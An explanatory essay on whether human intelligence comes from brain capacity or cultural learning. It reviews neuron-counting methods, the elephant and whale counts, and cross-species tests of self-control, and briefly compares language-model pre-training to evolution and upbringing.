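# Brain size, culture and the human mind, and what they suggest about machine intelligence

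## What is being asked, and how brain and upbringing can be told apart

Researchers who study human cognitive uniqueness ask which mental abilities set people apart from other animals and where those abilities come from. Descartes thought reason made humans unique, while Darwin saw no fundamental difference between the mental faculties of humans and those of the higher animals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this disagreement into experimental psychology. Most current explanations emphasize either the brain's greater processing capacity or what people learn from one another over generations.

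Each has an obvious difficulty. If a bigger brain were enough, elephants and some whales should outthink us, because their brains are larger than ours. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain weighed 4.6 kilograms, about three times as much as a human's. But a human brain does not seem to be enough either. Cross-cultural studies, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, have shown that exact, symbolic number concepts depend on cultural tools such as number words, though psychologists long assumed that everyone has these concepts. A person who grew up with no language and no teacher would almost certainly not arrive at arithmetic alone, though it would be unethical to test this.

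### Brain size, social learning and culture

Encephalization is an animal's brain size relative to the size expected for its body. The usual measure, the encephalization quotient, divides the animal's actual brain mass by the mass predicted from its body size, using a curve fitted across species. Humans score around 7 to 8, whales and dolphins around 3, and the African elephant 1.3.

That ranking is appealing partly because it puts people on top, but Herculano-Houzel and colleagues point out that it misplaces other animals. The elephant's quotient is close to a camel's or a squirrel's, even though it behaves differently from both. Capuchin monkeys score above the great apes, although the apes are more flexible in their behaviour. The team instead compares the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammal brain. They examined only one elephant, but it had 5.6 billion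 of these neurons, about a third of the human average of 16.3 billion.

Social learning is learning that depends on observing others or being taught by them. In practice it mixes with trial and error, since apprentices both watch others and try things for themselves. Culture is the knowledge, skills and habits that members of a group acquire from others and share. Many animals have some culture. Meerkat pups, for instance, learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced.

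The meerkats' habit goes no further than that, so it is not cumulative. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets out the minimum requirements: an animal changes its behaviour, others pick up the change by social learning, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this process to a ratchet, a toothed device that turns only one way.

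Homing pigeons may meet that minimum standard, because their routes grew shorter as inexperienced birds replaced experienced ones. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described a more demanding form of cumulative culture, in which culture improves over generations until it exceeds what one individual could invent alone. This form matters most for the human case. Boyd and Richerson were struck that the same kind of brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari desert and the Inuit live on Arctic ice, each with knowledge that the other lacks.

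### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about intelligence often switch between three questions: why humans differ from other species, why people differ from each other, and why human societies have changed so much in the last ten thousand years. An answer to one can be useless for another.

A chimpanzee and a child differ in genes, brain and surroundings all at once. Two children in the same town both have human brains, so comparing them leaves out the difference between human and chimpanzee brains. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that brain capacity is the difference between species, and they state that they make no argument about differences within a species.

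The caution is sensible. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies, and in each one individuals differed by 100% or more in their number of cortical neurons. The studies' averages range from about 10 to 21 billion, so the choice of subjects and counting method probably matters too. Whether such differences between people affect how well they think is a separate question from whether the difference between apes and people does.

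Genes change slowly, but in the last ten thousand years people have gone from foraging bands to cities. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, contrasts slow genetic change in humans with the extraordinary rate of social and cultural change. *Trust and Cooperation* likewise treats the recent transformation of civilisation as a sign of cultural evolution on a faster timescale. If a forager's brain ten thousand years ago was much like an engineer's today, there is good reason to credit culture with the difference between their societies. But it doesn't follow that a chimpanzee's brain could have made the same use of that culture.

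### When two causes multiply

Does human intelligence depend more on the brain or on upbringing, meaning the care, language, teaching and schooling a person receives while growing up? Some questions about which of two causes contributes more can be answered. The philosopher Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Physics has a law for each force, so we can calculate each contribution and compare them.

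Lewontin, a geneticist, gave an example of the opposite kind. If two men build a wall and both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't show who built more of the wall. For the same reason, we can't say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes.

Brain and upbringing seem to depend on each other, as bricks and mortar do in a wall. The table below gives invented scores on a reasoning test. "Poor" and "rich" refer only to human upbringing, so a wild chimpanzee belongs in the left-hand column although it has had a good chimpanzee upbringing.

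| | Poor human upbringing | Rich human upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| **Ape brain** | 4 | 20 |
| **Human brain** | 20 | 100 |

An ape without human teaching scores 4 and an educated person scores 100, a difference of 96 points. If we swap the brain first, the score rises from 4 to 20, and adding the upbringing then raises it to 100. Upbringing accounts for 80 of the 96 points, or five-sixths. If we instead give the ape a rich upbringing first, the score also rises from 4 to 20, and swapping the brain then raises it to 100, so the brain accounts for five-sixths. The same four scores can therefore support the claim that upbringing matters more or the claim that the brain does, depending on which we change first.

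Each change in this example multiplies the score by five, so one could call the causes equal. But real test scores rarely have a meaningful zero, and without one the ratios mean little. One could also average the two routes and give each cause half. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal framework for dividing responsibility between two yes-or-no risk factors once the outcome has occurred. Such rules can be useful, but they still need a convention for dividing the points that neither cause produces without the other, which here are most of the points.

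Researchers often sidestep the problem by asking about variation instead. They use the analysis of variance, a technique that splits each individual's distance from the average into parts. In Lewontin's notation:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the individual's score and m is the average of the whole population. G is the average score of everyone with the same genes, and E is the average score of everyone with the same environment. GE is the interaction, which is whatever the sum of G and E does not explain, and e is random error.

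Here brain takes the place of genes, and upbringing takes the place of environment. If all four cells of the table are equally common, the overall average is 36. Human brains and rich upbringings each average 60, which is 24 points higher. Adding both differences to the overall average gives a predicted score of 84 for the educated human. The actual score is 100, and the extra 16 points are the interaction. Across the whole population, brain and upbringing each account for 41% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and the interaction accounts for 18%.

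The brain's share and upbringing's share depend on who is in the population. Suppose 90% of the apes and 90% of the humans now get the rich upbringing. The score in each cell stays the same, so the causes work as before, but the brain's share rises to 82% and upbringing's falls to about 13%. The brain's share would be 100% if everyone got the rich upbringing, and upbringing's would be 100% if everyone had a human brain. Studies of differences between people therefore cannot settle what causes the difference between people and apes. Lewontin gave a related warning that even if a trait has a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genes account for all the variation in a population, a simple change of environment may alter it completely.

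He allowed one exception, when the effects of genes and environment simply add. A better environment then brings the same gain whatever the genes, so the analysis can recover the size of that gain in any population, though the shares of the variance still depend on how common each environment and each set of genes is. That assumption seems unlikely to hold here, because, as Cantlon and Piantadosi note, other primates do not reach a human child's level even when they get more direct social input than usual.

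Lewontin instead wanted the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The two-by-two table above is a very small example, and the useful work is finding the outcome for each cell.

### Where the evidence for each cell comes from

The data for the top left cell come from apes in the wild, in zoos and in research centres. The samples are often small and the apes live in particular conditions, which matters because chimpanzee groups differ from one another. On one measure of social tolerance, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the variation among chimpanzees was larger than the difference researchers had proposed between species.

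The evidence for an ape brain with a rich human upbringing comes from apes that people have raised at home or taught to use symbols. The bonobo Kanzi could understand spoken sentences, though his utterances were shorter than a two-year-old child's. Chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" have solved comparison problems that apes usually fail. So the score in this cell is higher than the one to its left on at least some tasks. The size of that difference matters a lot to the argument. If the invented 20 were 8, the second route through the table would give upbringing 4 points and the brain 92, while the first route would not change.

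The bottom right cell is the easiest to fill, but it is often filled badly, because psychologists have so often tested students in rich countries and generalized the results to all humans. The bottom left cell is hard to fill because nobody can withhold language and teaching from a child as an experiment. Researchers instead study children who suffered severe neglect, deaf children who had no early access to a language, and adults who never went to school. Neglected children usually lacked food, safety and affection as well, so a low score could have several causes. Unschooled adults still had language and a culture, so they belong somewhere between the columns.

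### The main positions

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that people stand out because genetic change gave them more information capacity, the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues offer an anatomical version of this view, attributing human abilities to the large number of neurons in the cortex.

The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that human minds stand out mainly because of social learning and the knowledge it brings, but its proponents emphasize different things. Tomasello emphasizes inherited skills for cooperating with others and learning from them. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasizes the accumulated culture itself, which he regards as the product of a "collective brain" of many connected people. The psychologist Heyes goes further in *Précis of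 Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that distinctively human ways of thinking, including imitation and language, are themselves products of cultural rather than genetic evolution.

None of these researchers thinks that one cause explains everything. Even the gadget view, as *The cultural evolution of teaching* describes it, includes a "genetic starter kit" with expanded capacities for learning and self-control. Cantlon and Piantadosi call their theory synergistic with some versions of the cultural one. The two sides disagree about what the genes changed. If the genes changed general capacity, then good social learning is largely a result of that change, because learning by watching someone requires taking in information at that person's pace, which is demanding. If they changed something specifically social, extra general capacity alone would not have been enough.

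They also disagree about what caused what. Henrich believes that the need to acquire and store cultural information caused the human brain to triple in size over the last two million years. If he is right, the bottom row of the table exists because of the right-hand column, and holding one cause fixed while varying the other would misdescribe how the two arose.

### From brains to networks

Cantlon and Piantadosi observe that the question of human uniqueness also bears on which mechanisms artificial intelligence is likely to need. An artificial neural network consists of simple linked units, and most of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in it, set how strongly one unit affects another. The closest counterpart of a parameter in the brain is a synapse, a junction between nerve cells whose strength changes with learning. A model's parameter count is therefore not comparable to the number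 of neurons in the human cortex, which is 16 billion.

In this rough analogy, the number of parameters corresponds to brain size, and training, which adjusts their values, corresponds to upbringing and culture. The second comparison is partly literal for a language model, because people wrote most of its training text. The two-by-two table also applies here (small or large network, little or much training), with the advantage that engineers can test every combination. It is still only an analogy, because artificial systems can reach the same result as people in quite different ways.

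Its main weakness concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Evolution has already shaped how a baby's brain grows, what the baby attends to and how it learns. A network usually begins with random parameter values and whatever its designers built into its structure, so pre-training may have to provide some of what a baby inherits through evolution as well as some of what a child learns.

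The comparison between networks and people depends a good deal on whether pre-training counts as upbringing or as evolution. If it is upbringing, networks look like very slow learners that need vastly more experience than a child. If it is evolution, it belongs with the brain, and the shorter stages of training that follow correspond to growing up. It is probably a mixture of the two, but it is hard to say in what proportion. In animals, genes carry what evolution produced and experience supplies the rest, whereas a network stores the results of both processes in the same parameters.

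## Counts of neurons in elephants, whales, birds and people

If people owe their abilities to greater brain capacity, the number of neurons in the cortex is a more promising measure of that capacity than brain mass. Researchers can't count the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex one at a time, so they estimate the number. Their two main methods give very different results for whales.

### How researchers count billions of cells

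*Isotropic Fractionator* (Herculano-Houzel and Lent, 2005) introduced a method of counting brain cells that destroys the tissue. The researcher cuts the brain into pieces, weighs them and grinds each one in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the number of cells. A dye makes the nuclei glow, and shaking spreads them evenly through the liquid. The researcher counts the nuclei in a few drops under a microscope and scales up to the full volume. To identify the nuclei that came from neurons, the researcher adds an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells.

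If a drop of 100 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei, a millilitre contains a million and 50 millilitres contain 50 million. If 4% of those nuclei carry the neuron marker, the piece of brain had 2 million neurons. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used this method on 148 blocks of cortex from the right half of one whale's brain and doubled the total.

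Counts from repeated samples of the same liquid agree well. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues (2014), in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) that is usually 10% or less and never above 15%. But this only measures how evenly the nuclei have spread. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) points out that grinding can damage nuclei, which lowers the count, and that sorting neurons from other cells depends entirely on the stain. A neuron that does not take the stain is counted among the other cells. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues (2017), in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, consider the known cases of this too few to matter.

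Stereology keeps the tissue intact and counts the neurons in a small sample of it. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used it on ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slabs a centimetre thick, laid a grid of points over each slab, and calculated the volume of the cortex from the number of points that fell on it. They then took small bars of cortex at regular intervals from a random starting place and cut one thin section from each. Under the microscope, they focused down through a box of known size within the section and counted the neurons inside it. Dividing the number of neurons counted by the total volume of the boxes gives a density, and multiplying that by the volume of the cortex gives the total. Counting inside a box also avoids double counting, which *The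 Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* notes can happen with thin slices when one nucleus lies across two of them.

Mortensen and colleagues put the error of each estimate at about 8%. They counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented roughly 190 million. But chance error depends on how many cells are counted and hardly at all on the total number. For 198 cells, it is about 1/√198, or 7%. The 8% doesn't include errors that repeat in every sample, such as mistaking another kind of cell for a neuron.

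The two methods have given similar counts when researchers have tried both on the same animal. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, for example, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) ground up the primary visual cortex from one side of a chimpanzee's brain and used stereology on the other side.

Even so, the well-known human figure is uncertain. von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells*, write that for half a century people believed the brain had 100 billion neurons. The usual figure is now 86 billion, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, shows that it comes from the brains of four men. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. Another laboratory used the fractionator on five women's brains and got an average of 67 billion, with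 an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and their brains were lighter, but Goriely finds no convincing explanation for the gap. Because the laboratories' averages differ by about 20%, the fractionator's real uncertainty may be larger than the 10% estimated from repeated drops.

### The numbers

The figures in the first row below come from four men's brains, which Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) examined with the fractionator in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*. The stereological figure for people comes from a different study with other subjects. An asterisk marks a number calculated from a rule, which lets us estimate counts for animals that are hard to obtain. The pallium is the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex.

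| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cortex or pallium (billions) | Basis of the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,509 | 86 | 16.3 | Fractionator |
| Human | | | about 21 | Stereology |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 28* | 6–7 | Fractionator |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257 | 5.6 | Fractionator, one animal |
| Northern minke whale | 2,684 | 57.5 | 3.2 | Fractionator, one animal |
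| Northern minke whale | | | 12.8 | Stereology |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 | – | 37.2 | Stereology, ten animals |
| Long-finned pilot whale | | | 3.5* | Rule for hoofed mammals |
| Killer whale | 6,052 | – | 4.7* | Rule for hoofed mammals |
| Raven | about 15 | 2.7* | 1.3* | Primate rule, adjusted for birds |
| Macaw | about 20 | 3.5* | 2.2* | Primate rule, adjusted for birds |

In counts made with the fractionator, people have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and more than any other animal in the table. But when neurons are counted by stereology, the pilot whale has nearly twice as many as we do.

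### Where the elephant keeps its neurons

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that 250.7 billion of one elephant's 257 billion neurons, or 97.5%, were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The cerebellum made up a quarter of the brain's mass. This elephant had almost 45 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals. The team suggests that the extra neurons might control the trunk or process infrasound, the very low-pitched calls that elephants use to communicate.

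The elephant's cortex weighs more than twice as much as ours, but its neurons are large and far apart. A milligram of the cortex's grey matter, which contains most of its neurons, holds 3,661 neurons on average, compared with 21,450 in humans.

This removes the elephant puzzle only if neurons in the cerebellum contribute much less to intelligence than neurons in the cortex. Before they counted the elephant's neurons, the same researchers had proposed that ability goes with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant scores far higher than people on that measure, and the researchers then favoured the cortex alone. They reasoned that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons are out of proportion to its cortex and so probably handle signals from elsewhere. But they also accept that the cerebellum contributes to cognition in other mammals, and that settling the matter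 would take a study of the elephant's connections. I don't think the revision is unreasonable, but a measure that researchers chose after seeing the awkward case deserves less credit for fitting it.

### A large primate brain

Within a group of related animals, brain mass and neuron number follow a fairly regular rule:

M = c × Nᵃ

Brain mass M is related to the number of neurons N by M = cN^a, where c is a constant for the group. If the exponent a were 1, a brain with twice the neurons would weigh twice as much. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give an exponent of 1.130 for primates and 1.291 for a pool of other mammals that includes rodents. The difference is larger in the cortex, where the exponent is 1.087 for primates and 1.576 for the other mammals. A primate lineage that evolves ten times as many cortical neurons therefore needs a cortex about 12 times heavier, while other mammals need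 one about 38 times heavier, because their neurons get larger as the number of neurons increases.

We can also use the rule in reverse to estimate the number of neurons from a brain's mass. For a brain of 1,509 grams, the primate formula gives 81 billion neurons, close to the 86 billion that Azevedo and colleagues counted. The formula for other mammals gives about 29 billion. These estimates are rough. For the minke whale, the second formula gives 46 billion, while the text of the same paper gives 38.7 billion.

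Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 109 tons, whereas a primate brain with that many would weigh 1.45 kilograms in a body of 73 kilograms. A rodent brain of human size would hold roughly 7 to 12 billion neurons, depending on whether brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power of 1.291 or 1.576. This is a long extrapolation, because no real rodent has a brain anywhere near this large.

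The human brain therefore looks like a scaled-up primate brain. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014) say that it fits every rule they have reported for primates and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. The cortex fits less well. A formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a primate brain of 1,460 grams, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion that people have. It also predicts too many for the chimpanzee. But the primate formula is still much closer to the human count than the formula for even-toed hoofed mammals, such as pigs and giraffes, which gives only 2 billion for a brain of our size.

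Goriely objects to building scaling laws on counts from so few individuals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reply that individuals of one species may differ by 20% to 50%, while their rules cover animals whose neuron numbers differ by a factor of thousands. I think both points are fair. Sparse data can show that primates and hoofed mammals follow different rules, but one shouldn't conclude much from the difference between 81 and 86 billion neurons.

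Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to fractionator counts by Olkowicz and colleagues described in the commentary *Bird brains*. A larger share of those neurons is also in the pallium, the part of the brain that matters here. From the same data, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. The table's estimates for birds are twice the primate prediction, divided between the pallium and cerebellum in these proportions, and leave out the small remainder of the brain.

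A raven has about 1.3 billion pallial neurons, a fifth of a chimpanzee's cortical number, but *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens and great apes perform similarly on tests. Small bird brains can hold surprisingly many neurons, which helps the case for explaining intelligence by neuron count rather than brain mass, but the ravens' results also suggest that other factors matter.

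### The whales

Whales and dolphins share an ancestor with the even-toed hoofed mammals. Kazu and colleagues predicted in 2014 that if neuron number scales with cortex size in whales as it does in their land relatives, even a very large whale cortex would have fewer neurons than ours. In the same month, Mortensen and colleagues published a count of 37.2 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale, with individuals ranging from 29.1 to 46.3 billion. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons does not explain people's superior cognitive abilities, at least compared with whales.

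One should compare counts made by the same method. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists a study with a human average of 21 billion neurons, which was counted by stereology, as the whale's were. Using this figure reduces the whale's lead, but the whale still has nearly twice as many neurons as we do, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the number explains our abilities.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by using the fractionator on a minke whale, a species for which stereologists had reported 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They found 3.2 billion, close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primates had predicted for a cortex of that mass. If the rule holds for other whales, the pilot whale has about 3.5 billion and the killer whale 4.7 billion, both fewer than a chimpanzee has.

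Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the fourfold disagreement between the methods to undersampling in the earlier study. It examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 possible sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, which they calculate is less than one neuron per counting frame. They add that neurons are denser in some parts of the whale's cortex than in others, so a sparse sample may not represent the whole cortex.

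This doesn't seem to me enough to explain the gap. Counting about 200 neurons produces a chance error of roughly 7%, as with the pilot whales. Uneven density doesn't explain the gap either. Even if all of the whale's grey matter were as dense as the densest piece measured with the fractionator, which had 4,510 neurons per milligram, it would hold about 5.1 billion neurons, far below 12.8 billion. One of the methods must have an error that repeats from sample to sample.

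The team argues that the fractionator can't be at fault, because its count of non-neuronal cells agrees with the earlier one. They found 133.5 billion such cells in the cortex, a third of which they attribute to blood vessels, and the earlier stereological study found 98.2 billion glial cells (the brain's supporting cells). If grinding had destroyed most of the nuclei, the fractionator's count of non-neuronal cells should have been low too. But that count includes the white matter beneath the cortex, and the grey matter alone had 47.5 billion non-neuronal cells. If the stereologists counted glia only in grey matter, as Mortensen and colleagues did in their pilot whales, the two counts don't agree.

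The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the stain missed neurons. If 9.6 billion of the minke's cortical neurons had failed to take the stain, they would have been counted with the 133.5 billion other cells and made up only 7% of that group, too small a share to notice. However, the stain marked the expected number of neurons in the whale's cerebellum, which is evidence against this possibility.

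I find the lower whale counts more believable, mainly because a rule from land animals predicted the minke result in advance, but I don't consider the matter settled. The fractionator's evidence comes from one whale and from people with a stake in the method. Herculano-Houzel also edits the journal that published the count, though she had no part in its review. The pilot whale result, in turn, comes from a laboratory that specializes in stereology. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite an old direct count in a fin whale that found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, nearly three times the minke's average. The obvious test is to use both methods on the same piece of whale cortex, as Miller and colleagues did with the chimpanzee.

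### If whales really do have more neurons

Even if pilot whales do have 37 billion cortical neurons, people who credit human intelligence to the brain could argue that whale neurons form a less capable system.

Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, offer the best-known version of this reply. They argue that intelligence among mammals fits a combination of factors better than it fits brain size. The factors are the number of cortical neurons, how tightly they are packed, the distance between them and the speed at which signals travel along their fibres. Together these determine what Dicke and Roth call general information processing capacity, which is close to what Cantlon and Piantadosi mean by information capacity.

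A signal's travel time is the distance divided by its speed. A signal that covers 10 centimetres at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds. In a brain twice as wide, it takes 20 milliseconds unless the fibre conducts twice as fast. The distance between neighbouring neurons also matters. Their average spacing grows with the cube root of the volume each one occupies, so at the densities given above, an elephant's cortical neurons are about 1.8 times as far apart as ours.

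For pilot whales, though, low packing density is a weaker reply than it looks. Stereologists calculate the number of neurons by multiplying density by volume, so accepting their count of 37 billion means accepting their density of about 30,900 neurons per cubic millimetre. Mortensen and colleagues describe this density as lower than in people, but it is higher than the fractionator's human figure of 21,450 per milligram, and a milligram of brain is about a cubic millimetre. If we reject their density as too high, the count falls too, and there is no surplus of neurons to explain.

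Whales have a thin cortical sheet with a large area. *The primary visual cortex of Cetartiodactyls* describes the pilot whale's visual cortex as thin but rather densely populated. Thinness already lowers whales' neuron count by reducing the volume of the cortex, so discounting the neurons again would require evidence that a thin cortex makes each one less useful. There is some reason to think it does, because the layer that receives much of the incoming information in other mammals is poorly developed or missing in whales, which changes how signals enter the cortex and move through it. But this is a difference in wiring, and thickness is only indirect evidence of it.

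Slow conduction is a better reply in principle, because neuron counts don't measure it. *Evolution of the human brain* argues that wiring and signal time limit what any brain can do. A pilot whale's brain weighs more than twice as much as ours, so many of its signals have further to go. The added delay depends on how fast the fibres conduct, and whales could compensate with thicker ones. Mortensen and colleagues measured cells and volumes, so their data can't show whether whales do.

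Whale neurons may also differ from those of other mammals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite work showing that minke whale neurons have shorter branches than a giraffe's and fewer of the small spines that receive signals. All of the minke's cortical neurons also contain a protein linked to heat production, compared with about 35% in its hoofed relatives. Manger, one of the team, has long argued that whales evolved large brains to keep warm in cold water. If whale neurons partly serve to produce heat, treating them as equal to primate neurons is a mistake. This also applies if the lower counts are right, since 3.2 billion whale neurons may not do the same work as that many monkey neurons.

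Whales might be very intelligent despite having no technology. They have no hands and can't light fires in the ocean, so they could never have developed cooking, pottery or metalwork. I think we can therefore learn very little about their brains from their lack of technology, and for the same reason we shouldn't measure human intelligence by technology alone. But lacking hands doesn't explain a poor result on a task that doesn't require them.

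The evidence from such tasks is mixed, and it comes from bottlenose dolphins rather than pilot whales, which have the record neuron count. Mortensen and colleagues note that captive bottlenose dolphins can work with symbols, tell which of two quantities is smaller and apparently recognise themselves in mirrors. Manger disputes how much this shows, partly because dolphins fail the most advanced tests of understanding what happens to hidden objects. When Mortensen and colleagues wrote, the cognitive abilities of pilot whales were unknown, and so was the neuron count of the well-studied bottlenose dolphin. The whale data can't refute a link between neurons and ability until both have been measured in the same species.

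### From a count to an ability

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of neurons in the pallium the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates. It predicts the elephant's abilities better than brain mass does, and the great apes' abilities better than encephalization does. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which bird species with more pallial neurons also innovated more often. Neuron counts can therefore help us guess how capable an unfamiliar species is. They also test the capacity view, which would be much weaker if chimpanzees had turned out to have more cortical neurons than people.

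The human case alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because we already believed that people were the most intelligent animals, and researchers tried mass, relative mass and total neurons before settling on a measure that puts us first. Encephalization appealed for the same reason. A measure would be more convincing if it also ranked the other animals correctly, on tests that nobody used to choose it.

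Comparing chimpanzees with people doesn't let us work out how much ability each extra neuron adds, because people have about two and a half times as many neurons but also differ in wiring and upbringing. We also can't tell from the counts whether the extra neurons provide general capacity or something specifically social.

Among people, even the link between brain mass and neuron number is doubtful. In the data Goriely obtained on five women, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while another weighed 1,386 grams and had 62 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that rules that hold between species may not hold between individuals. Neuron counts also don't measure what a person has learned, since babies have most of their cortical neurons at birth, years before they can read or do arithmetic.

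## Learning tested across species and in animals bred for larger brains

If brain size matters for intelligence, animals with larger brains should do better on tests of learning, even when humans are left out. Researchers have looked for this pattern by giving many species the same tests, and by breeding or engineering animals with larger brains and raising them in the same conditions as the comparison animals.

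### Overall brain size against encephalization

Laboratories have given different primates different tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) pooled the published experiments and used a statistical model to give each genus, or group of closely related species, one score across all the tasks. Some genera did consistently better than others, and the great apes scored highest. The researchers took the scores as a measure of domain-general cognition, which helps with many kinds of new problems, unlike a bird's memory for where it hid its food.

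Robert Deaner and three colleagues then asked which of eight measures of brain size best predicted these scores. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* (2007) reports that the sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, which makes up most of the mammalian cortex, were both good predictors. The measures that corrected for body size were not, which counts against encephalization, a correction of that kind.

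The correction for body size may fail because it treats all the extra brain tissue of a large species as tissue for running a large body. If larger species also tend to be smarter, the correction removes part of the difference researchers want to measure. Deaner still thought some correction was probably necessary. Men, for instance, have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ.

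*A farewell to EQ* (2021) proposes a smaller correction for body size, based on comparing males and females of the same species. The sexes can differ greatly in size but are presumably about equally intelligent. In primates with large sex differences, brain mass rises roughly as body mass to the power of 0.27. By that figure, an animal ten times heavier than another needs only 1.9 times as much brain to be equally capable. The exponent of two-thirds common in encephalization quotients would give 4.6 times. The smaller correction also fits the results of primate tests better than the usual quotient does.

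These studies can't show whether brain mass or the number of neurons matters more, because the two rise almost in step among primates. Separating their effects requires studying animals whose neurons are packed more or less densely than those of primates.

MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, extended the comparison to other mammals and to birds. According to *The comparative science of "self-control"* (Beran, 2015), they gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. In the A-not-B task, an animal learns to find food in one place, then watches it being moved to another. The animal fails if it searches the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food out of the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall.

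Absolute brain volume best predicted success, while the size of a species' social groups predicted it poorly. Beran welcomed the data but denied that they gave any insight into how self-control evolved. Researchers usually define self-control as giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. In the cylinder task, an animal only has to hold back a useless movement, which is a simpler ability.

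### Small brains that do well

The link between brain size and self-control is also less general than a study of 36 species might suggest. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, point out that MacLean and colleagues found a significant correlation between brain size and the A-not-B score only among monkeys and apes. There was no sign of one among the other mammals (p = 0.71).

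Birds present a more obvious problem. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports that these three members of the crow family performed about as well as great apes on the cylinder task, with far smaller brains. *Bird brains* notes, however, that absolute brain size did predict scores among birds. So brain size may be a useful guide to performance within a group of animals whose brains are built alike but a poor one between groups, as one would expect if the number of neurons matters more than brain mass.

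Other birds don't fit even that explanation very well. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits, which weigh less than 20 grams, succeeded on about 80% of trials, nearly as often as crows and apes. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* reports that parrots, which have plenty of neurons in the pallium, did markedly worse than the crows. They improved a lot with practice, so the task may be a poor measure of their self-regulation.

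Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2016), in *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?*, suspected that non-primates fail the A-not-B task because they have trouble following a human hand as it moves the food. They trained some New Caledonian crows to track rewards in a moving hand and gave others unrelated training. The crows with hand-tracking practice were more likely to pass afterwards. Since the practice had not enlarged their brains, at least part of the original gap between primates and other animals probably came from how the experimenters presented the food.

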